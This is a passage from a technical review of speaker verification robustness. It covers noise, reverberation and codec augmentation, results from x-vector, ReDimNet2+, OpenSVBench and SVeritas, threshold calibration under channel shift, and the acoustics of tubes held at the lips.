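Adding noise is the simplest alteration. The usual source is *MUSAN* (Snyder, Chen and Povey, 2015), a free collection with more than 900 noises, 42 hours of music and 60 hours of speech in twelve languages. The program picks a noise recording and a signal-to-noise ratio, which says by how many decibels the speech should exceed the noise. If P_s and P_n are the average powers of the speech and the noise, it multiplies the noise by

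α = √( P_s / (P_n · 10^(SNR/10)) )

and adds it to the speech. At 0 decibels the two have equal power, and at 15 decibels the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues (2018), in *X-Vectors*, used 0 to 15 decibels for noises and 5 to 15 for music. They also mixed three to seven talkers into a babble, which they kept 13 to 20 decibels below the speech.

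The program adds a room's reverberation by convolving the recording with the room's impulse response. Measuring these responses takes time, so most are simulated. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, used the image method, which treats each reflection as sound from a mirror image of the speaker behind the wall. The distance to each image gives the reflection's delay, and the number of walls the sound has bounced off determines how weak it is. The researchers drew the length and width of rectangular rooms from three ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 30 and 30 to 50 metres), the height from 2 to 5 metres, and a single absorption coefficient for all the walls from 0.2 to 0.8. They simulated 200 rooms per range and 100 responses per room, for a total of 60,000 responses. They also gathered 325 measured responses from three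 existing databases. OpenSLR distributes both sets in its *Room Impulse Response and Noise Database*.

Simulated room responses lack the rich late reverberation of real rooms. Ko and colleagues tested how much this matters for recognizing speech recorded with distant microphones. Training on clean speech alone gave a word error rate of 56.3%. Adding copies of the speech with simulated medium-sized rooms lowered it to 40.4%, and using measured rooms instead lowered it to 38.6%. When they also added noises from particular points in the room, the error rates were nearly equal, at 34.9% with simulated rooms and 34.7% with measured ones. Speaker recognition may be more sensitive to the difference because it depends on finer properties of the sound than word recognition does.

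Even the smallest simulated room is a poor approximation of a hollow object at the lips. A room of 1 by 1 by 2 metres with an absorption coefficient of 0.2 has a reverberation time of about 0.16 seconds. Its resonances merge above roughly 570 Hz, and most of the formant range lies above that frequency. Ko and colleagues remark that a neural network cannot extrapolate to recordings that differ sufficiently from its training examples.

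Codec augmentation compresses the recording and decodes it again, which leaves the codec's distortions in the sound. Filters remove everything above or below some frequency, or cut out a band. SpecAugment masks the spectrogram instead of changing the sound, blanking out a random band of frequencies or stretch of time so the network cannot depend on any one region. Rouvier and Bousquet's toolkit can also simulate the absorption of high frequencies by air, clipping, and aliasing, which creates false frequencies when a system samples a sound too slowly.

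Whether a network learns to ignore a change in playback speed depends on how the altered recording is labelled. Playing a recording at 0.9 times its speed lowers all its frequencies by a tenth, including the formants, much as a longer vocal tract would. Rouvier and Bousquet label the result as a new speaker because its pitch has changed, so the network learns to separate the altered voice from the original. If the recording kept its old label, the network would learn to treat both as the same speaker. Developers therefore have to decide which changes count as a different channel and which as a different person, and an object that lengthens the vocal tract is a borderline case.

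Altering the training speech less can make a model more accurate. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) compares two ways of augmenting data for DINO, using a small network. The equal error rate was 8.85% when every segment had both reverberation and noise added, and 7.00% when the data mixed unaltered segments, segments with one alteration and segments with both.

### What augmentation did for the x-vector

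The x-vector experiments of 2018 helped make augmentation standard. Snyder and colleagues trained on about 91,000 recordings, mostly English telephone calls, from about 7,000 speakers, and sampled all audio at 8 kHz. They added two altered copies of the set to the original recordings, choosing babble, music, noise or a simulated room at random for each recording. They could augment the data for the embedding network, for the PLDA model that compares the embeddings, or for both. They tested on English speech from videos (Speakers in the Wild) and on Cantonese telephone calls. The table compares the x-vector system with an i-vector system trained on the same data.

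| Augmented training data | x-vector, videos | x-vector, Cantonese calls | i-vector, videos | i-vector, Cantonese calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.40% | 8.00% | 9.29% | 9.23% |
| For PLDA only | 7.56% | 7.45% | 8.64% | 8.92% |
| For the embedding only | 7.19% | 6.29% | 8.89% | 9.20% |
| For both | 6.00% | 5.86% | 8.04% | 8.95% |
| For both, with VoxCeleb added | 4.16% | 5.71% | 7.45% | 9.23% |

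Without augmentation, the x-vector was slightly worse than the i-vector on the videos. With augmentation, the x-vector's error fell by 36% on the videos and by 27% on the Cantonese calls. Augmenting the training data for the i-vector extractor did little. These results fit the explanation that augmentation helps components trained with speaker labels. The x-vector network and PLDA both use speaker labels, and both benefited. The i-vector's matrix T is trained without them, so an altered copy only adds another difference for it to represent. A second i-vector system, which takes its input features from a speech recognition network, fits this explanation less well, because augmenting its extractor's training data lowered the error on videos from 9.10% to 7.27%.

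The last row adds real microphone speech from 1,191 people in VoxCeleb. This data reduced the x-vector's error on videos by almost a third but hardly changed the result for telephone calls. It included new speakers as well as new channels, but more speakers alone should also have helped on the telephone. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the similarity between the added recordings and the test videos.

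### ReDimNet2+ and its seven corpora

In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach on a larger scale. They started from the public version of ReDimNet2, which Yakovlev and Okhotnikov had already trained with MUSAN noise, room responses and changes of speed. They left its design unchanged and added codecs, filters and six further corpora to the training.

| Corpus | Speakers | Hours | Material |
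|---|---|---|---|
| VoxBlink2 (a subset) | 11,053 | 1,458 | YouTube videos |
| VoxCeleb2 | 5,994 | 2,442 | Interviews on YouTube |
| 3D-Speaker | 10,000 | 1,125 | Mandarin dialects, several devices and distances |
| CN-Celeb | 997 | 274 | Chinese web videos of many genres |
| CN-Celeb2 | 1,996 | 1,090 | Chinese speech from the web |
| TidyVoice | 6,657 | 745 | Read speech in 62 languages |
| KeSpeech | 27,237 | 1,542 | Read Mandarin and subdialects |
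| Total | 63,934 | 8,675 | |

KeSpeech supplies 43% of the speakers, but having many speakers does not by itself make a model tolerant of different channels. 3D-Speaker probably improves that tolerance more per hour of audio, because its recordings cover several devices and distances.

Borodin and colleagues added codecs because the VoxBlink2 files they used for training differed from those they set aside for evaluation. A program that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality gave a poor rating for coloration, an unnatural balance of frequencies, to 6.2% of the training files and 41.4% of the evaluation files. The evaluation files also took up fewer bytes per second after lossless compression, with a median of 14,021 against 21,040 for the training files. Lost bandwidth could explain the smaller size, but so could silence or different encoding settings, and the paper treats both measurements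 only as a reason to try codecs.

Half of the training examples remained unaltered. Another 20% went through a codec, 20% through waveform alterations, and 10% through both. The codec stage used twelve formats, from MP3 and Opus to the μ-law coding of telephone lines, although one of them, FLAC, is lossless and so leaves the audio unchanged. In the waveform stage, filters, noise and simulated rooms each had a probability of 0.3, and speed changes had a probability of 0.1. If these probabilities apply only within that stage, about 9% of all examples received a simulated room. With a probability of 0.2, the program also masked parts of the spectrogram or pasted in a patch from another example.

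Borodin and colleagues evaluated every model on random four-second excerpts. They used the three VoxCeleb1 lists and a stress test with 26 degraded versions of the VoxCeleb1-O recordings. They computed a single equal error rate from the pooled scores of all 26 versions, so the error rate also rises if one codec shifts the model's scores relative to another codec. The table gives equal error rates, and every run except the last starts from the public model.

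| Training run | VoxCeleb1-O | Three lists pooled | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ReDimNet2, no further training | 1.60% | 2.42% | 7.21% |
| VoxBlink2 | 2.41% | 3.41% | 5.60% |
| VoxBlink2, margin raised gradually | 2.14% | 3.27% | 5.50% |
| VoxCeleb2 added | 1.73% | 2.40% | 4.62% |
| 3D-Speaker and both CN-Celeb sets added ("multi-domain") | 1.10% | 1.59% | 3.70% |
| TidyVoice added | 0.99% | 1.54% | 3.63% |
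| KeSpeech added | 0.94% | 1.56% | 3.52% |
| Multi-domain, 10 passes through the data instead of 6 | 0.87% | 1.46% | 3.30% |
| All seven corpora, 10 passes | 0.79% | 1.42% | 3.23% |
| Large-margin fine-tuning of the public model | 0.44% | 0.89% | 2.28% |
| All seven corpora, then large-margin fine-tuning | 0.35% | 0.82% | 1.99% |

Large-margin fine-tuning is a final round of training on longer excerpts, here six seconds, in which the correct speaker's score has to exceed the other speakers' scores by a larger margin.

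In the VoxBlink2 run, the model seems to have gained one kind of tolerance and lost another. Its error on degraded speech fell by more than a fifth, while its error on clean VoxCeleb speech rose by half. When VoxCeleb2 was added back to the training data, the pooled clean error returned to its old level and the stress-test error fell further. Vaquero and colleagues had seen something similar with joint factor analysis, where using telephone and microphone data together worked for both channels. But Borodin and colleagues suspect that the high fixed margin was too severe for the start of the new training, which could also explain the worse clean result. A run with a gradually rising margin did somewhat better, but it also used a different learning rate and fewer passes, so it is unclear whether the margin made the difference.

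The whole table has the same problem, because corpora, excerpt length, learning rate and duration changed between runs, and no run used the new data without the codecs. The table therefore supports the recipe as a whole, as the paper states, but does not show how much the codecs contributed.

Fine-tuning alone cut the public model's stress-test error from 7.21% to 2.28%, which is 94% of the total improvement. Training on all seven corpora first lowered the error by only another 0.29 percentage points, which limits how much those corpora can have contributed to the final result. It is unclear why fine-tuning helped so much, because Yakovlev and Okhotnikov had already ended their own training with the same margin and six-second excerpts. The paper does not specify which corpora the fine-tuning run used, so new recordings and codecs may also have contributed to the gain.

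The starting point may also have been unusually weak. ReDimNet2's published error on VoxCeleb1-O is 0.29% with full recordings, but here it was 1.60% with four-second excerpts. Shorter excerpts make the task harder, but under the same protocol the error of another network, CAM++, rose only from a published 0.71% to 0.79%. A mismatch between the public ReDimNet2 model and the new set-up could have inflated the error in the first row, making the improvement look larger.

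### Tolerance inside the widened range

The degraded recordings in the stress test come from the same families of codecs, filters, noises and rooms as the alterations used in training. A fall from 7.21% to 1.99% is thus evidence that the model copes with the kinds of change it has practised on. Such evidence is useful to a telephone bank whose callers use those codecs. It says little about a channel of another kind, and none of these alterations was designed to imitate a solid object at the lips. Borodin and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic degradations need not cover all real failures, and they recommend testing on real telephone and internet calls. (Results for other recording conditions, with models trained in various ways, are a separate matter.)

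The 1.99% figure is uncertain even within this range. In a separate measurement of computing speed, which used fixed six-second excerpts, the same paper reports a stress-test error of about 9.0% for its model and a clean error of 0.49%. Longer excerpts should, if anything, lower the error. The paper warns against mixing the two sets of figures but does not explain why they differ more than fourfold on degraded speech and so little on clean speech.

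### Adapting a model after training

Retraining a network for each new channel takes a lot of computation, so many systems keep the network and adjust its embeddings or scores. The simplest adjustment is centring, in which the operator averages the embeddings of unlabelled recordings from the new channel and subtracts that average from each embedding. If the channel shifts every embedding by the same vector, centring removes the shift. Snyder and colleagues centred their embeddings with development recordings from both test collections.

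Another method, correlation alignment (CORAL), which Rouvier and Bousquet's toolkit includes, also matches the way embeddings spread out around their average. If C_old and C_new are the covariance matrices of centred embeddings from the training data and the new channel, each training embedding x becomes

x′ = C_new^(1/2) · C_old^(−1/2) · x.

The operator then trains PLDA on the converted embeddings, which keep their speaker labels. The covariance contains differences between speakers as well as between recordings, and CORAL cannot separate the two without labels from the new channel.

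Score normalisation works one step later. It takes the scores that a trial's recordings get against a fixed group of other speakers, subtracts their mean from the trial's score and divides the result by their standard deviation. This removes any shift that affects all the scores equally.

Centring and CORAL need recordings from the new channel. An operator can gather them for a new telephone line, but can hardly do so for an object that one caller happens to hold in front of their mouth.

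*Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither speaker labels nor recordings from the new channel. The method artificially degrades a recording and computes embeddings of both versions with an existing network, which stays fixed. A second, much smaller network then learns to turn the degraded version's embedding into the original's. After training, this second network corrects every embedding before the usual cosine comparison.

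Their loss function takes account of how badly some recordings have suffered. All embeddings have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is the counterpart of the bell curve for directions on such a surface, and its concentration κ says how tightly they cluster around a central direction. Let d be the number of values in an embedding and s the cosine between the corrected embedding and the original one. Leaving out constants, the negative log-likelihood of the original embedding is approximately

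ℓ ≈ κ · (1 − s) − ((d − 1)/2) · log κ.

For each pair, Kim and colleagues choose the κ that makes this smallest, which is (d − 1) / (2(1 − s)). Putting it back into the formula leaves a multiple of log(1 − s) plus a constant. Since 1 − s is half the squared distance between the two embeddings, training can minimise the average of

log( ‖x_clean − x_corrected‖² + ε ),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero.

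With an ordinary squared error, a pair at distance 1 pulls on the corrected embedding ten times as hard as a pair at distance 0.1. The logarithm reverses this ratio, so recordings nearly destroyed by noise no longer dominate the training. The degradations included noise at up to a hundred times the power of the speech, simulated rooms, and a telephone line with μ-law coding.

The correction improved the equal error rates of two existing networks slightly:

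| Test set | ECAPA-TDNN, before | After | ResNet-34, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1-O | 0.91% | 0.88% | 0.88% | 0.88% |
| CN-Celeb | 18.28% | 17.89% | 14.54% | 13.78% |
| VOiCES (distant microphones) | 6.50% | 6.17% | 5.62% | 5.30% |
| VC-Mix | 2.96% | 2.82% | 3.07% | 2.98% |

The largest relative gain was just under 6%, on VOiCES, but the minimum detection cost there worsened slightly for both networks, from 0.366 to 0.374 for ECAPA-TDNN and from 0.300 to 0.302 for ResNet-34. An application that has to keep out many impostors would therefore gain nothing in VOiCES conditions.

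The form of the loss also mattered. With a plain squared-error loss and otherwise identical training, ECAPA-TDNN's error on VoxCeleb1-O rose to 1.05%, worse than with no correction. SEED, an earlier method that corrects embeddings with a diffusion model, raised it to 2.49% when trained on the same broad range of degradations. SEED did much better with its own, milder training recipe. With that recipe, it reduced ResNet-34's error on VC-Mix to 2.68%, lower than the new method did.

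The small network learns from much the same noises, rooms and telephone effects that developers already use for augmentation. It also receives only the embedding, so if an unfamiliar channel moves Anna's embedding to where Ben's normally lies, the network gets the same input for both people and has to return the same output.

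## How much accuracy falls when recording conditions change

The ReDimNet2+ stress test used the same kinds of degradation as training, so it didn't show how well a model handles unfamiliar recording conditions. Shangguan and colleagues addressed this with OpenSVBench, which combines existing recordings from meetings, dinner parties, broadcasts, phones, tablets and distant microphones. In real recordings, the microphone, language and speaking style often change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Benchmarks that add noise or room reverberation to otherwise identical speech can isolate the effect of each change, but they are less realistic.

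### Eighteen models and eleven kinds of difficulty

OpenSVBench has 9.15 million trials in 26 sets from 16 public sources. Shangguan and colleagues sorted the sets into eleven groups by main difficulty, such as distance or accent. They tested 18 public models without further training and scored every trial by cosine similarity.

Their overall measure, the macro EER, weights the eleven groups equally. Each trial set first gets its own equal error rate. If ēₛ is the average EER of the sets that source s contributes to a group, and the group has m sources, then

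E_group = (1/m) · Σₛ ēₛ and EER_macro = (1/11) · Σ E_group.

The noise and reverberation group, with 55,000 trials, therefore counts as much as the media speech group, with 4.65 million.

The best model had a macro EER of 9.96%. It uses w2v-BERT 2.0, the same pretrained encoder as Li and colleagues' system, which reached 0.14% on VoxCeleb1-O. This roughly seventyfold difference does not measure the effect of new recording conditions alone. The 0.14% comes from a single list with forty speakers, all in the kind of interview recordings on which the system had trained. The 9.96% averages over half-second clips, whispers, dialects, overlapping talkers and recordings made years apart, and much of this has little to do with the acoustic channel. The two systems may also differ, because the 0.14% comes from the developers' own tests and the 9.96% from a released model.

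A fairer comparison uses the same models for both datasets. Fourteen of the 18 models had VoxCeleb in their training data. In the media speech group, their error rates averaged 2.24% on the VoxCeleb lists and 16.09% on CN-Celeb. The error rate was about seven times higher on CN-Celeb, but CN-Celeb differs from VoxCeleb in language and genre as well as in recording conditions.

The table gives the average over all 18 models for the groups that matter most here.

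| Group | Sources | Trials | Mean EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | CN-Celeb | 440,000 | 27.36% |
| Accent and dialect | GLOBE, 3D-Speaker | 236,848 | 24.76% |
| Channel and device | 3D-Speaker, FFSVC | 252,000 | 15.49% to 17.58% |
| Distance | 3D-Speaker, AliMeeting, CHiME-6, FFSVC | 498,196 | 15.49% to 17.58% |
| Overlapping talkers | AliMeeting, CHiME-6 | 204,600 | 15.49% to 17.58% |
| Noise and reverberation | VOiCES | 55,000 | below 15.49% |

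(Shangguan and colleagues give one range for channel and device, distance, overlap and short recordings together.)

Changes of genre and accent reduce accuracy more than the changes in any of the acoustic groups. Even the five best models had error rates of 26% to 27% on genre and 20% to 22% on accent and dialect. The genre figure may include some channel effects, because CN-Celeb's genres range from interviews to singing and live broadcasts, which people record in different ways. Shangguan and colleagues warn that their groups do not isolate causes.

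The result for noise and reverberation comes from one corpus, VOiCES, which contains read English speech played through loudspeakers in furnished rooms, often with music, television or chatter in the background, and recorded with microphones at various distances. The rooms and microphones were real, but no live speaker was present, and a few rooms cannot represent all the places where people use speaker verification. The relatively low average does not show that reverberation is a minor problem.

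Good results on one corpus do not guarantee good results on another, even within a group. Shangguan and colleagues ranked the 18 models on each trial set and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings on the two device sets were similar, with a correlation of 0.81. The average for the distance sets was 0.64, but the correlation between the CHiME-6 set and one of the FFSVC sets was only 0.30. Between CN-Celeb and VoxCeleb1-E it was 0.13, so a model's rank on the usual test material barely predicts its rank on Chinese web videos. An operator planning to use distant microphones would have to test the candidate models on recordings from a similar set-up.

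### The model trained on 3D-Speaker

One of the 18 models was trained on 3D-Speaker, the Mandarin corpus recorded with several devices at several distances. It ranked twelfth overall, with a macro EER of 14.17%, but Shangguan and colleagues found it relatively strong when the channel, device or distance changed. This fits the idea that networks learn to ignore the kinds of change present in their training data.

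However, 3D-Speaker also supplies trials to both of these groups. The test speakers may be new to the model, but the corpus's devices and distances are not, so the model's good results could be limited to recording conditions like those in this corpus.

Two findings weaken the objection. On device and distance, the model's error on the 3D-Speaker trials was no lower than its average error on the other sources. And when Shangguan and colleagues removed all 3D-Speaker trials from the benchmark, the macro EER rose by only 0.68 percentage points, to 14.85%. Dialect alone more than accounts for this rise. The model's error was 12.0% on 3D-Speaker's dialect trials and 28.89% on GLOBE, the other source in that group, so removing 3D-Speaker raises the group's average by 8.4 points and the macro average by 0.77. The device and distance results must therefore have improved slightly.

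This is not conclusive, because the 3D-Speaker trials might be harder than the others. FFSVC and AliMeeting are also in Mandarin, so a model trained on Mandarin may have an advantage on them regardless of the microphones.

Two models with the CAM++ architecture were trained on different data, one on VoxCeleb2 and the other on a corpus of about 200,000 Chinese speakers. On the channel and device test, where all the speech is Mandarin, the Chinese-trained model had an error of 14.5% and the VoxCeleb2 model 17.9%. On VOiCES, which is in English, the Chinese-trained model had an error of 23.5% and the VoxCeleb2 model only 6.5%. Since the architecture was the same, the training data evidently made a large difference, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of familiar acoustics from that of a familiar language. Separating them would take two networks trained on the same speakers and sentences,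 one with recordings from a single device and the other with recordings from several.

### Noise, rooms and codecs at chosen levels

*SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) took the more controlled approach, adding noise and room responses to recordings from Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud on their own devices. The noise was Gaussian (a steady hiss), environmental, or crosstalk from other voices, at signal-to-noise ratios of 25, 15 and 5 decibels. The rooms had three levels of severity, set by reverberation time. The table gives the equal error rates of two of the six models tested, ReDimNet (the predecessor of ReDimNet2) and ECAPA-TDNN.

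| Noise and room severity | ReDimNet, noise only | ReDimNet, noise and room | ECAPA-TDNN, noise only | ECAPA-TDNN, noise and room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.69% | | 6.13% | |
| Gaussian, 25 dB, room 4 | 9.47% | 42.82% | 9.21% | 35.50% |
| Gaussian, 15 dB, room 3 | 16.02% | 22.52% | 12.66% | 18.03% |
| Gaussian, 5 dB, room 2 | 21.75% | 28.19% | 18.95% | 21.89% |
| Environmental, 25 dB, room 4 | 5.95% | 39.43% | 8.49% | 35.93% |
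| Environmental, 15 dB, room 3 | 10.52% | 19.36% | 13.62% | 15.88% |
| Environmental, 5 dB, room 2 | 25.04% | 32.75% | 24.46% | 25.82% |
| Crosstalk, 25 dB, room 4 | 8.59% | 39.25% | 15.06% | 36.55% |
| Crosstalk, 15 dB, room 3 | 20.50% | 26.19% | 26.00% | 24.54% |
| Crosstalk, 5 dB, room 2 | 38.97% | 41.23% | 37.97% | 37.73% |

Crosstalk reduces accuracy the most at high levels, presumably because the interfering sound is also a voice. Faint environmental noise has little effect on ReDimNet, whose error rises by just over one percentage point at 25 decibels.

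The most severe room brings both models most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. This happens with every type of noise, even at 25 decibels, where noise alone does far less harm, so the room must cause most of the damage. Baali and colleagues took their room responses from Ko and colleagues' collection, which developers commonly use for augmentation. The models may therefore have already been trained on these rooms, and training on a kind of degradation may not protect a model when the degradation is strong enough.

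The loudest noise is always paired with the least reverberant room and the faintest noise with the most reverberant one, so the figures cannot show how the error grows with reverberation at a constant noise level. There is also no result for a room without noise.

Detection cost can look far worse than the equal error rate (EER). With Gaussian noise at 15 decibels and no room effects, ECAPA-TDNN had an EER of 12.66%, but its normalised minimum detection cost (minDCF) was 1.00, which is no better than rejecting every speaker.

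Baali and colleagues also tested models on real meeting recordings from the AMI corpus. When the microphones were distant instead of close to the speakers, ReDimNet's error rate rose from 12.12% to 34.96% for women and from 17.27% to 34.65% for men. ECAPA-TDNN's rose from 21.69% to 36.04% for women and from 20.27% to 35.00% for men. Even with close microphones, error rates were several times higher than on unaltered Common Voice speech, so meetings were harder for reasons besides microphone distance, such as the way people talk in them.

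The results for codecs are much less useful. Baali and colleagues conclude that codec compression causes substantial losses, but on otherwise clean speech ReDimNet's error was 4.65% with a codec and 4.69% without, and ECAPA-TDNN's was 6.15% with and 6.13% without. For each of the six models, the figures for GSM, AMR and Opus are also identical to two decimal places, even when noise and room effects are added. That is implausible, because these codecs work differently and run at different bit rates. It looks as if the same processed audio, or the same row of results, was used for all three. The figures therefore don't show whether codecs reduce accuracy.

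*Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations* (Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that mismatched conditions made ECAPA-TDNN, TitaNet, ECAPA2 and ReDimNet less accurate. The tests covered distant speech, noise and music as well as changes in domain, sampling rate and codec.

### Whether degradations add up

A caller in an echoing kitchen with the radio on has two problems at once. If the effects of degradations simply added up, developers could measure each one separately and predict the result of any combination. Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *InterBias-SV*, put this to the test by comparing four error rates. For conditions A and B, the departure from additivity is

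IE = EER(A and B) − [EER(A) + EER(B) − EER(clean)].

Suppose the error is 2% on clean speech, 5% with noise and 4% with an emotional voice. Adding the two increases to the clean rate gives a predicted error of 7% for emotional speech in noise. If the measured error is 9%, IE is the difference, +2 percentage points.

The SVeritas results allow a rough test of whether the effects of room and noise add up, even without an error rate for the room alone. If they did, a given room would raise the error by the same number of points whatever the noise, but it does not. For ECAPA-TDNN, the room of severity 3 raises the error by 5.4 points with Gaussian noise and 2.3 with environmental noise, but lowers it by 1.5 with crosstalk. The difference is much larger for TitaNet, another of the six models. The mildest room raises its error from 17.35% to 44.05% with Gaussian noise at 5 decibels, but only from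 36.97% to 38.73% with crosstalk at the same level. One reason may be that Baali and colleagues applied the room response to the speech and the noise together, so the room changed the noise as well.

Kamel and colleagues' own results look more orderly at first. Their collection holds 4,068 results from 17 experiments, three of which include all four required error rates. The table gives figures in percentage points of EER for the seven models trained to recognise speakers.

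| Combination | Mean departure | Standard deviation | Share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group and codec | +0.26 | 2.04 | 52% |
| Emotion and noise | +0.88 | 3.01 | 34% |
| Time between recordings and codec | +0.24 | 0.94 | 62% |

The mean departures from the prediction are close to zero, but individual departures are often much larger, ranging from −5.9 to +13.9 points for emotion and noise. Crosstalk at 5 decibels raised the error above the prediction for all seven emotions, by an average of 3.8 points for happy speech and 9.1 for fearful speech. With environmental noise at 25 decibels, the average departures were all between −0.5 and −0.1 points. A developer who relied on the overall mean would underestimate the error in the conditions where it is highest.

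The emotion experiment also has few trials per result, with 276,480 trials spread over 960 results, or 288 each. If half of these were genuine, as the design intended, one false rejection changes the false rejection rate by 0.7 percentage points, which is close to the mean departure of 0.88. The predicted error was zero or negative in 243 of the 441 comparisons, which suggests that many of the single conditions were too easy to produce measurable errors.

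Kamel and colleagues also could not confirm that the four error rates in each comparison came from matching trials, or that every result came from the model named beside it. Some of the information on recording conditions is also unverified. The older test code that accompanies the results could substitute another model without recording the change, return unaltered audio when a codec failed, and draw environmental noise and crosstalk from the same folder. They do not know how much the published results depend on this code. They therefore call the means descriptive and warn against using them to justify skipping tests of combined conditions.

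Each of the three experiments pairs a codec or noise with something about the speaker or the time of recording, so none combines two acoustic conditions. The uneven increases in SVeritas are more relevant to a room combined with noise, and they give developers good reason to test that combination.

### A low error rate with the wrong threshold

If all the scores shift by the same amount, the EER stays the same, but the old threshold can become useless. Ferrer and colleagues point out that a threshold chosen on one dataset rarely works well on another, even when the two seem very similar.

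In an invented example, scores on a familiar channel follow bell curves that average 0.60 for genuine speakers and 0.10 for impostors, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. The operator sets the threshold halfway between them, at 0.35. This is 2.5 standard deviations from either mean, so the system wrongly rejects about 0.6% of genuine speakers and wrongly accepts about 0.6% of impostors. A new channel then lowers every score by 0.30, perhaps because customers enrolled over one kind of microphone and now call over another. The last column of the table gives the normalised detection cost with nineteen impostors for each genuine speaker, as in OpenSVBench.

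| Channel | EER | False rejections at 0.35 | False acceptances at 0.35 | Cost at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.12 |
| All scores 0.30 lower | 0.6% | 69% | almost none | 0.69 |
| All scores 0.20 higher | 0.6% | almost none | 31% | 5.9 |

After the downward shift, the system rejects more than two thirds of genuine callers. It accepts no impostors, so an operator who monitors only fraud would not notice the problem.

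Scores can also shift upwards, for instance if both recordings in a trial contain the same strong room effect and the network treats it as part of the voice. The system then accepts nearly a third of impostors, and its weighted error is almost six times that of a system that rejects everyone.

Score shifts between channels also raise the equal error rate (EER) when calls from different channels share a threshold. If half of the calls come over the familiar channel and half over one that lowers all scores by 0.30, the best shared threshold is 0.20. The EER is then 7.9% for all calls together, compared with 0.6% on each channel separately.

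OpenSVBench computes a separate EER for each of its 26 trial sets, so its averages don't reflect any shift in scores between sets. The best model's average EER of 9.96% therefore assumes a separate, suitable threshold for each set. An operator who uses one threshold for all callers should expect a higher error rate on the same mix of recordings, unless calibration or a rule for rejecting unfamiliar recordings compensates. Kamel and colleagues recommend choosing a common threshold on separate development data and reporting false acceptances and false rejections at that threshold.

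## How tubes, masks and hands filter a voice

Rooms, microphones and codecs alter a voice after it leaves the speaker. A tube, surgical mask or hand in front of the mouth alters the sound as it leaves and can also change how the person speaks. In the source-filter equation, R(f) = C(f) · V(f) · G(f), a tube held just clear of the lips mainly changes the channel, C(f). Pinching the nose changes the vocal tract's filter, V(f), and whispering replaces the source, G(f). The tube's effect is the easiest of the three to calculate.

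### Standing waves in an open tube

When a pulse of high pressure reaches the open end of a tube, the air can suddenly spread out in all directions. Most of the pulse then reflects into the tube as low pressure. At the other open end, the low pressure reflects as high pressure, so after one round trip the pulse has its original sign and direction. If the next pulse from the voice arrives at that moment, the two add up and form a standing wave, in which the pressure varies most in the middle of the tube and hardly at all at the ends. Standing waves also form at higher frequencies, whenever a whole number of periods fits into the round trip.

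The round trip is twice the tube's length L, so the lowest resonance would be at c/(2L), where c is the speed of sound. But some air just outside each end moves along with the air inside, which makes the tube behave as if it were longer. Ahmed and colleagues use an end correction of 0.8 times the diameter d, based on earlier measurements:

f₀ = c / (2(L + 0.8d)).

The other resonances form a harmonic series, fᵢ = i · f₀. The speed of sound in dry air, c, is 20.05 · √T metres per second, where T is the temperature in kelvin. At 20 °C, c is 343 metres per second.

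One of the six plastic pipes in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments was 87 centimetres long and 5.2 centimetres wide. Without the end correction, its lowest resonance at 20 °C would be 197 Hz. With the correction, its effective length is 91.2 centimetres and the resonance falls to 188 Hz. They list 191.48 Hz, which would fit a room at 25 °C and a further adjustment of 1%, about the difference they found between the formula and real tubes. The next resonances are at 383, 574 and 766 Hz.

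The formula assumes that both ends of the tube are open. If a speaker's lips sealed one end, that end would reflect high pressure as high pressure, so a pulse would need two round trips to return to its original state. The lowest resonance would fall to about half the frequency, and the other resonances would be its odd multiples, as in the simple tube model of the vocal tract. Real lips would seal the tube only partly and would join it to the vocal tract. Ahmed and colleagues asked people not to press their lips against the tube because their model does not cover that case.

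### How sharp the resonances are

A standing wave loses energy in two main ways. Some sound escapes through the ends, and friction at the walls, where the air cannot move, turns some into heat. Ahmed and colleagues estimate the two losses at the lowest resonance and combine them into the quality factor Q₀:

δ_rad = 2πA f₀² / c²,

δ_wall = √(μ / (ρ A f₀)),

Q₀ = 1 / (δ_rad + δ_wall).

Here A is the tube's cross-sectional area, μ the viscosity of air (1.81 · 10⁻⁵ kg/(m·s)) and ρ its density (1.18 kg/m³). Widening a tube without changing its resonance frequency increases the radiation loss and reduces the friction loss.

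For the 87-centimetre pipe, the formulas give about 0.0042 for radiation and 0.0061 for friction, and so a Q of about 97, but the paper's table lists 77. Ahmed and colleagues do not explain the difference, though they mention other losses that are hard to quantify. The results below are calculated from the tabulated 77 and were not measured directly.

The lowest resonance has a width of f₀/Q = 191.48/77, or about 2.5 Hz. At the edges of this band, the tube passes half as much energy as at the centre. After the voice stops, the resonance keeps ringing, and its amplitude falls to 37% of its initial value in one time constant, Q/(πf₀), or 0.13 seconds. It decays by 60 decibels, to a thousandth of its initial amplitude, in 6.9 time constants, or about 0.9 seconds. With a Q of 97, the resonance would be 2.0 Hz wide and take 1.1 seconds to decay by 60 decibels.

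A single echo strengthens some frequencies only modestly. The pipe produces a long series of echoes 5.2 milliseconds apart. Near the lowest resonance, each echo is about 96% as strong as the one before. Dozens of these echoes have to arrive in step to build up a peak, and they do so only very close to a resonance frequency.

Higher resonances lose energy faster. Ahmed and colleagues estimated from measurements how Q changes with the harmonic number i and settled on

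Qᵢ = Q₀ / ⁴√i.

For the 87-centimetre pipe, this gives the following values. Neighbouring peaks are always 191 Hz apart.

| Harmonic | Frequency | Q | Width of the peak | Decay by 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 Hz | 77 | 2.5 Hz | 0.88 s |
| 5 | 957 Hz | 51 | 19 Hz | 0.12 s |
| 10 | 1,915 Hz | 43 | 44 Hz | 0.05 s |
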